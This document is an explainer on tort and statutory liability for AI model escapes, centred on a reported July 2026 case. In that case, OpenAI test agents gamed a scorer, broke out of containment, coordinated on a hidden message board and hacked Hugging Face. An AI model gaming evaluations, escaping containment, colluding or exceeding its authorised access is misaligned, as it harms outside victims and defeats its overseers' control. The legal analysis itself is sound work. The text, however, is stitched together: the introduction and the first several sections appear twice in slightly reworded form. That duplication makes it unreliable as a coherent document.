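# Civil Liability for Negligent AI Releases: Strict Liability, Containment Duties, Certification and Incident Reporting

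## Releases, escapes and the basic rules of civil liability

Civil liability is the legal duty to remedy harm one has caused to someone else, usually by paying money. For artificial intelligence (AI), the question is who pays when a system harms a person or business outside the company that built it, such as a shop whose website goes down or a firm whose servers the system breaks into. Courts mostly have to apply rules that judges developed for road accidents and explosives, although legislators in a few American states have introduced bills written for AI. The question was largely theoretical until July 2026, when AI models being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

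### Civil claims and compensation

In a civil claim, one party, the claimant, asks a court for a remedy against another, the defendant. The victim normally decides whether to sue and must produce evidence showing that their version is more likely true than not. The usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to put the victim, so far as money can, where they would have been without the harm. Tort law governs such claims when the defendant's duty comes from the general law rather than a contract. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, so the rules in California can differ from those in New York.

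In a prosecution, the state brings the case, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment. A fine or civil penalty normally goes to the state, and its size depends on a statutory tariff or the gravity of the breach. A victim can therefore receive nothing even when a company pays a large fine. Courts can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, which may prevent further harm but doesn't compensate anyone for harm already done.

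Compensation makes up the victim's loss and shifts its cost to whoever caused it, which gives that party a reason to prevent a repetition. The strength of this incentive depends on how closely awards match losses. If half the victims cannot prove their case, or the company goes bankrupt before paying, it bears only part of the risk it creates and other people bear the rest. "Full liability" means that the developer bears the whole loss its system causes to others, with no part left uncompensated because of difficulties of proof, contract terms, caps on damages or insolvency.

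The gap matters most for third parties, who have no contract with the developer and do not use its system. Unlike customers, who can read the warnings, negotiate terms or buy elsewhere, they usually learn of the risk only when they are harmed.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Porcaro (2026) explains in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that most tort liability in the United States is of this kind. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message must pay, because a reasonable driver would have watched the road. But if the driver was attentive and driving at a sensible speed, and the cyclist swerved without warning, the driver owes nothing. When nobody could reasonably have prevented an accident, the victim bears the loss.

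Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Porcaro's example is blasting with dynamite. Tunnels and mines need it, but debris can still land where nobody expected, even when the crew does everything right. If a rock goes through a neighbour's roof, the blasting company pays, whether or not the crew measured the charge properly. The neighbour still has to show that the blast caused the damage. American law reserves this rule for a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done with care.

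Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product. If a bottle of lemonade explodes in a shopper's hand because the glass had a flaw when it left the factory, she can recover from the bottler by showing the flaw and the injury, without proving that anyone was careless. In such a case product liability looks like strict liability, and the bottle is easy to call defective because it can be compared with sound ones. When every unit is alike and the complaint is about the design or the warnings, courts often end up asking what a sensible maker would have done, which is close to asking about negligence. Product liability also presupposes a product that somebody has put on the market, and an AI model that never leaves the laboratory may not be one.

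Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed that employee impeccably. On his reading, the same rule does not currently cover AI systems, because an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties of its own. A California statute, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025 and now in force, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz (2026) notes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. A claimant still needs some rule that makes the company liable in the first place.

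### What "negligent release" can mean

A call for "full liability for negligent releases" could mean either of two laws. Under the first, the victim must prove that the developer was careless, and then recovers the full loss. The second is strict liability, where the word "negligent" expresses disapproval but has no legal effect, because the developer pays for any harm its release causes others, even if it was careful.

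Suppose a developer tests a model for six months using the best known methods and then releases it, and the model wipes a stranger's database, causing $10 million in damage. The stranger recovers nothing if the law requires carelessness, but recovers the full $10 million under strict liability, which does not require it. If the testing was careless, the stranger should recover $10 million under either rule, but without strict liability they must prove the carelessness from records on the developer's computers.

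### Release, internal deployment and escape

A release makes a model available outside the company that developed it. The developer usually keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it as a product, such as a chatbot, or through an interface that customers connect to their own software. The developer can then monitor use, filter requests and switch the model off.

A developer can instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The difference mattered to Hugging Face during its cleanup. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models behind interfaces, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then did the analysis on its own machines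 with GLM-5.2, whose weights are public.

Two further situations involve no release. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without release. An escape happens when a model acts on outside systems without permission during training, testing or internal use. Sending commands that reach somebody else's computers is enough, even if the model does not copy itself anywhere.

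As Weil observes, external deployment triggers most existing and proposed AI regulation. Before that point, the developer's own policies govern most of what happens. A statute that applies to "a developer that releases a model" would not cover a prototype that attacks a stranger from inside the laboratory. Ordinary negligence law could still apply to that attack, because it depends on how the defendant behaved, wherever the behaviour took place.

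Official statements have not always distinguished releases from escapes. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office said that OpenAI "released an experimental artificial intelligence model" in July 2026, although the complaint was about an escape. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", but a week later it corrected this, describing the second model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended for the public. The correction could matter in court, because a law on preparing models for release might well cover a pre-release model but not a prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, in a version with more safeguards than the one under test. The same model can therefore be released and also escape, so a statute has to specify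 which event it covers.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

OpenAI, the most likely defendant, gave the fullest account of the escape in its technical report of 26 August 2026. It was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It ran the models as agents, which could take actions on a computer as well as write answers. To see their full ability, it switched off the filters that its commercial products use to block dangerous cyber activity. The evaluation environment was supposed to cut the agents off from the internet and mostly from each other.

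Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They exploited previously unknown flaws in software inside the test environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The prototype did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

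METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside source for the number of agents. It was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 later took part in the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models were trying to get the test solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

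METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them long, METR left much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. I would trust the headcount only as an estimate.

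## Releases, escapes and the basic rules of civil liability

Civil liability is the legal duty to remedy harm one has caused to someone else, usually by paying money. For artificial intelligence (AI), the question is who pays when a system harms a person or business outside the company that built it, such as a shop whose website goes down or a firm whose servers the system breaks into. Courts mostly have to apply rules that judges developed for road accidents and explosives, although legislators in a few American states have introduced bills written for AI. The question was largely theoretical until July 2026, when AI models being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

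### Civil claims and compensation

In a civil claim, one party (the claimant) asks a court for a remedy against another (the defendant). The claimant is normally the victim, who decides whether to sue and must prove with evidence that their version of events is more likely true than not. The usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to put the victim, as far as money can, where they would have been without the harm. Tort law is the set of rules for such claims when the duty comes from the general law rather than a contract. In the United States, tort law belongs mostly to the states, so the rules in California can differ from those in New York.

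In a prosecution, the state brings the case, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment. A fine or civil penalty normally goes to the state, and its size depends on a statutory tariff or the gravity of the breach. A victim can therefore receive nothing even when a company pays a large fine. Courts can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, which may prevent further harm but doesn't compensate anyone for harm already done.

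Compensation repairs the victim's loss and moves the cost to whoever caused it, which gives that party a reason to prevent a repetition. This incentive works only to the extent that awards match losses. If half the victims cannot prove their case, or the defendant goes bankrupt before paying, the company bears only part of the risk it creates and strangers bear the rest. "Full liability" means that the developer bears the whole loss its system causes to others, with no reduction for problems of proof, contract terms, caps on damages or insolvency.

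The gap matters most for third parties, meaning victims who have no contract with the developer and do not use its system. A customer can read the warnings, negotiate terms or buy elsewhere, but a third party usually learns of the risk when they are harmed.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who reads a message at the wheel and hits a cyclist must pay, because a reasonable driver would have watched the road. But if the driver was watching the road and driving at a sensible speed, and the cyclist swerved without warning, the driver owes nothing. When nobody could reasonably have prevented an accident, the victim bears the loss. Most tort liability in the United States is based on negligence, as Porcaro (2026) explains in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*.

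Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Porcaro's example is blasting with dynamite. Tunnels and mines need it, but debris can still land where nobody expected, even when the crew does everything right. If a rock goes through a neighbour's roof, the blasting company pays once the neighbour shows that the blast caused the damage. The court doesn't need to ask whether the crew measured the charge properly. American law applies this rule mainly to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done with care.

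Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product. If a lemonade bottle explodes in a shopper's hand because the glass was flawed when it left the factory, she can recover from the bottler by showing the flaw and the injury, without proving that anyone was careless. This looks like strict liability, but how strict it is depends on the kind of defect. A flawed bottle is easy to call defective because it can be compared with the sound ones. When every unit is alike and the complaint is about the design or the warnings, courts often ask what a reasonable maker would have done, which is close to a negligence test. Product liability also applies only to products that have been put on the market, so it may not cover an AI model that never leaves the laboratory.

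A company can be liable for what its employees do even when the company itself was careful. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired, trained and instructed that employee impeccably, as Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*. On his reading, claimants cannot use this rule for AI systems for now, because an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties of its own. In California, a statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, now in force, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz (2026) notes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. A claimant still needs some other rule that makes the company liable in the first place.

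### What "negligent release" can mean

A call for "full liability for negligent releases" could mean either of two different laws. Under a negligence rule, the victim must prove that the developer was careless, and then recovers the full loss. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm its release does to others, careless or not, so the word "negligent" would express disapproval but have no legal effect.

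Suppose a developer tests a model for six months using the best known methods and then releases it, and the model wipes a stranger's database, causing $10 million in losses. The stranger recovers the $10 million under strict liability but nothing under negligence, which requires the developer to have been careless. If the testing was slapdash, the stranger should recover $10 million under either rule, but under negligence they would have to prove that it was slapdash, using records stored on the developer's computers.

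### Release, internal deployment and escape

A "release" makes a model available outside the company that developed it. Usually the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it as a product, such as a chatbot, or through an interface that connects to customers' own software. The developer can then monitor use, filter requests and switch the model off.

A developer can instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows the practical difference. Staff investigating the break-in first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models behind interfaces, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real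 attack commands. They then did the work on their own machines with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public.

Two further situations involve no release. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without releasing it. An escape happens when a model's commands reach somebody else's computers without permission during training, testing or internal use, even if the model does not copy itself anywhere.

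Both matter because, as Weil observes, external deployment triggers most existing and proposed AI regulation. Before then, the developer's own policies govern most of what happens. A statute that applies only to developers that release a model does not cover a prototype that breaks into a stranger's computers from inside the laboratory. Negligence law has no such trigger and depends on how the defendant behaved, wherever that happened, so it can cover a break-in that the statute does not.

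Official statements have not always distinguished release from escape. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released an experimental artificial intelligence model" in July 2026, although its complaint is about an escape. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it corrected this, saying that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended for the public. The correction could matter in court, because a law on preparing models for release might well cover a pre-release model but not a prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial model, and customers use a version with more safeguards than the one under test. A single model can therefore be on sale and also escape, so a statute has to specify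 which event it covers.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

OpenAI, the most likely defendant, gave the fullest account of the escape in its technical report of 26 August 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It ran the models as agents, which could take actions on a computer as well as write answers. It switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its commercial products so that it could see the models' full ability. It had designed the evaluation environment to keep the agents off the open internet.

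Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They exploited previously unknown flaws in software inside OpenAI's research environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The prototype did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

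The number of agents comes from an outside source, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 later took part in the attack. OpenAI first reported that the models were trying to get the test solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

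METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and its team spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The transcripts, about 1,300 in all, were so long that the team left much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable", so the headcount is only a good estimate. The limits of scope matter more for liability. METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to change, and it left out the earlier incidents in training. The independent evidence therefore covers what the agents did, and the public record of whether OpenAI took reasonable care rests mainly on OpenAI's own account.

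That account is fairly candid. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that it could continue. On 5 July they took a compromised service offline, and two days later the cyber tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Weil called OpenAI's precautions "not obviously careless" within days of the company's first statement, before any of this was public. The case for negligence now looks stronger.

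Attribution was slow. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, nine days after the compromise began and a week after it ended. It told the public on 21 July. If OpenAI had never made the connection, Hugging Face might not have known whom to sue.

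The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's production system, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. It later reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Much of the loss was therefore the cost of rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and paying outside forensic specialists. Hugging Face's disclosure does not include a figure for this cost.

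After OpenAI disclosed its incident, companies including Anthropic and Google reported similar cases of unauthorised access during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

### Who has sued, and for what

Weil wrote in July that Hugging Face did not appear inclined to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for every record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

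On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in California under the state's unfair competition law. Business Today explains that the group based its right to sue on its own staff time and resources spent on the incident. Hugging Face took no part in the suit. Lotz reports that the group wants an injunction against unauthorised access to computers.

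California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit against OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms a community at large). According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he seeks injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. No court had ruled when that report appeared. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

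None of these remedies is based on how much Hugging Face lost. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might instead count violations another way, such as by computer or by day, and reach a far larger sum.

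At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, a released product, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). By then Florida had complained about both the product's release and the Hugging Face breach. Its attorney general first accused OpenAI of knowingly releasing and marketing a dangerous chatbot. In September he cited the breach in asking a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

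Hugging Face itself would start a damages claim from an unusually good position, because OpenAI has named itself as the source, has documented its decision to reduce the safeguards, and can afford to pay. Hugging Face would still have to prove fault, which Weil considers the hardest part.

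## What a victim must prove in negligence

To win damages from OpenAI in negligence, Hugging Face would have to prove all four elements of the claim. *Panel*, Keith's (2026) report on a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion of rogue AI agents, lists them: the defendant owed a duty of care (duty), it failed to take reasonable precautions (breach), the claimant suffered an injury that the law recognises (damage), and the failure caused the injury (causation).

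### Duty

Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. An AI developer therefore owes it to strangers as well as customers, both during testing and after release.

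OpenAI would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. In one example from that 2024 article, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm gets out through a flaw in the containment and damages machines around the world. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that existing law would make the developer liable. They also warn that foreseeability is flexible, and that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability for it seems unfair.

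### Breach

A developer breaches its duty when it takes less care than a reasonable developer would, given the risk and the cost of reducing it. Courts consider expert opinion and industry practice, and a defendant that ignored the industry's safety standards has a weak defense. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues described best practices for frontier AI as still emerging, so a court would have fewer established practices to compare OpenAI's conduct with than it would for a hospital or a railway.

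Weil thinks Hugging Face's strongest argument is that OpenAI was negligent in running the models with reduced safeguards, but doubts that the decision was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew at the time and the benefits it could expect from testing a less constrained model. If the filters had been left on, the test would have partly measured their effects. OpenAI also kept other precautions: written rules forbidding this sort of conduct, training meant to make the models follow those rules, and an environment with very limited network access.

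The contrary view is that OpenAI contained the models carelessly, regardless of the filters. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the models ran with reduced guardrails because the test environment was supposed to isolate them. If so, OpenAI relied heavily on that isolation, and a reasonable developer would have secured it with matching care. Keith records doubts about whether OpenAI isolated the environment adequately, monitored the agents and acted quickly enough once it discovered what they were doing.

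OpenAI can reply that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. That defense would be decent for an ordinary office network, but it is weaker for a test meant to measure how well models exploit security flaws, because a developer running such a test should expect the models to look for a way out.

Hugging Face's stronger argument seems to be about containment. It could accept that the test was worth running without filters and still argue that OpenAI should not have resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, given the warnings its staff had already seen. OpenAI would call this hindsight, and a jury would have to decide what the warnings meant to the staff who received them.

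Proving negligence is expensive. The claimant must first establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing a frontier model. Weil notes that the defendant holds the relevant evidence, and that even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what they intend. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that expert witnesses may be hard to find. Many specialists outside the big laboratories used to work in them, some probably still hold shares, and independent testers need the laboratories' cooperation to get access to models. He expects victims of egregious behaviour to find enough evidence to reach a jury. But the cost and uncertainty lower the settlements victims can get, and some may never sue.

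### Causation

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened even if the defendant had taken proper care. Hugging Face has an advantage here because OpenAI admits that its agents carried out the attack. Other victims will have a harder time. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if an AI system helps a thief steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved or whose system it was.

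Hugging Face would still have to connect its loss to a particular failure. If the failure was resuming the tests on 7 July, the connection is close, because the break-in began four days later. If the failure was switching off the filters, Hugging Face must show that the filters would have stopped the agents. Its cleanup offers some support, because the commercial filters that blocked its attack logs might also have blocked the agents' commands.

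Defendants sometimes argue that another person's unforeseeable act broke the chain between their carelessness and the harm. No outsider intervened in July, and California's AB 316, the 2025 statute on AI autonomy, bars OpenAI from arguing that the agents' own choices broke the chain. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the statute took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI system. A developer can still win in California by showing that it took reasonable care.

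Elsewhere, a defendant can still try to blame the AI system, but this defense may fail. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), in which the airline argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told the customer. The law firm expects American courts to do the same.

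### Damage and purely economic loss

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property far better than their money. If a careless driver crashes into a bakery, the baker can recover for the broken oven and for the bread she could not sell while it was broken, because the lost sales result from damage to her property. If the crash also blocks the road and a café further along loses a day's customers, the café normally recovers nothing. Its loss is purely economic, because it lost money without any injury to its people or damage to its property.

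Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with two cases. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an inaccurate audit report, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court refused recovery because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. In Robins Dry Dock v. Flint (1927), a dry dock dropped a steamboat's propeller, and the US Supreme Court refused to compensate a business whose only connection with the boat was a contract with its owner. Judges worry that, without the rule, one careless act could make a defendant liable to an unlimited number of people. The rule formally limits the duty of care, but it affects a claimant when the court examines what they have lost.

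It could be a serious problem for Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan describes a very similar case, in which a malfunctioning model repeatedly enters somebody's online database. The model destroys nothing, but the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect against it. He concludes that tort law offers the owner no redress, citing Intel v. Hamidi, a 2003 decision in which California's highest court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass because they had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked.

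Hugging Face has a somewhat better case than that database owner, because the agents ran their own code on its machines and some of the machines had to be rebuilt. It could argue that this was property damage and that its other costs followed from it. A court might accept the argument for the rebuilt machines and reject it for the forensic work on systems the agents had only looked through. Weil does not discuss the economic loss rule in his article, but the rule may be as large an obstacle as proof of fault for a victim whose main loss is a cleanup bill.

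The rule produces odder results in cases of fraud. Suppose a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer. Ramakrishnan argues that existing doctrine treats the developer like a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying plausible things about the market. People who lose money by following the parrot cannot sue the trader for letting it escape. The ordinary law of negligence treats the two cases alike, though most people would see a great difference between them. Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black hole".

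### Why the model's own conduct does not settle the matter

Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. It would have made OpenAI pay if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but it does not cover a model, which is neither an employee nor a legal person.

Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On the firm's reading, companies therefore cannot defend themselves by claiming that their software acted independently. But a victim still has to prove that OpenAI was careless, because someone who uses a tool with reasonable care is not usually liable when an accident happens.

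Legislators or judges could change this by treating a model as if it were an employee. Weil thinks OpenAI would then probably be liable for the July breach. He gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a patron's arm while working the door, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil likens the agents to the bouncer working the door because they were pursuing a high score, the goal OpenAI had given them. But if METR is right that the agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer, OpenAI could argue that they were defeating the purpose of the test. An employer is not liable for an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

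Ramakrishnan opposes the change, among other reasons, because vicarious liability depends on a continuing relationship, which ends when the developer publishes a model's weights and strangers run it on their own machines. He compares the developer to a non-profit that gives a young man job training and is not responsible for what he later does while working for someone else.

His deeper objection is that the rule makes the court judge the wrong party. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer connected it to an unreliable database. If the model had good reason to trust the database, it was not "negligent", so the user recovers nothing under vicarious liability even though the developer was careless. The rule can also distort the developer's incentives. A developer might prevent misuse of a model's hacking ability by training it to refuse suspicious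 requests, or by checking customers' identities before giving them a version that refuses less. If the developer is liable whenever its model is careless, it has a reason to prefer refusal training even where identity checks would prevent more harm.

It is also hard to say what a careful model would have done. A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of doctors, but once nearly all doctors use the same model, its errors become the professional standard. A household assistant that burns down a house has no human counterpart for comparison. Ramakrishnan also points out that the rule would miss other culpable parties, such as an outside firm that tested the model badly, because that firm is not plausibly the model's employer.

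These are good objections to a general rule, but most carry little weight in the case of the July breach, because the prototype had never left OpenAI's hands and breaking into a company's servers resembles a deliberate wrong. Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability for deliberate wrongs raises few conceptual difficulties and would largely fill the gap in remedies. A rule confined to acts that would be deliberate wrongs if a person did them, and to models still under the developer's control, would avoid much of his criticism. Ordinary negligence would still govern open-weight models and outside testers.

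### The federal hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) looks like a more natural claim for a company whose servers were hacked. This federal statute prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It is mainly a criminal law, but a victim who has lost at least $5,000 can also sue. Losses under the Act include the cost of responding to an intrusion, so a cleanup bill that might not be recoverable in negligence would qualify.

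The obstacle is intent, because OpenAI's staff intended to run a test and nothing in the public accounts suggests that any of them chose Hugging Face as a target. Dickinson Wright observes that intentional or knowing conduct is hard to attribute to a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

On 4 August 2026, in Amazon v. Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity, an AI company, sells a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon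 store, then sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

The appeals court set the injunction aside. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person, and the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. The user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's own browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. The court also worried that a broader reading might make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. Amazon's claim under California's computer-access statute did not succeed either, which matters because the non-profit group that sued OpenAI in September also relies on that statute.

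The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, before any trial, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It relied on how Perplexity had built the product, and noted that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" of the user and Perplexity's servers (quoted in the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

The Hugging Face breach differed in almost every respect that mattered to the court. No customer directed the agents to Hugging Face, and they started in OpenAI's own research environment. If the agents were tools, OpenAI was presumably the one using them. An earlier Ninth Circuit case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, is closer, because the court there held a company liable for directly causing messages to be sent on Facebook's site. Hugging Face might therefore satisfy the "access" part of the Act, but treating the agents as tools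 would require it to show intent among OpenAI's staff, where intent is hardest to find.

Ropes & Gray stress that website owners can still enforce their terms of service by suing for breach of contract. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so the platform may have another claim under those terms. Third parties with no contract would not have that claim.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would relax the intent requirement for AI agents. Congress had not passed it when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that it would treat those who run agents differently from those who build them.

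An operator would come under the CFAA if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss, even if it did not intend the hack. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is worse than carelessness. MeriTalk's summary applies the word to the agent, which would again raise the problem of judging a machine's state of mind. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead describes users who deploy an agent "in a reckless way", which a jury could judge.

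A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. It was measuring how well its agents could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could. Hugging Face would no longer have to prove intent, and it could probably avoid the economic loss rule by suing under the statute. It would still have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable, which is essentially the same as proving breach in negligence.

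The bill is therefore milder than some of the talk around it. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability, and Hawley has often compared AI agents with faulty products. According to MeriTalk's summary, the bill would excuse a developer with reasonable safeguards, which strict liability would not.

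### Ramakrishnan's two repairs to negligence

Ramakrishnan would rather have judges extend negligence than replace it. To address the remedial black hole, he proposes that developers have a new duty to take care not to create and release agents that do things which would be deliberate torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. Developers would still be liable only for their own carelessness.

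He rejects a general duty to avoid causing others economic loss, or even to avoid enabling fraud, because it would apply to too many people. A programmer who teaches a teenager to code shouldn't normally have to defend a lawsuit when the teenager later commits fraud online. He argues that an AI developer is in a different position because it made both the agent and its disposition to misbehave. Many developers have also promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour.

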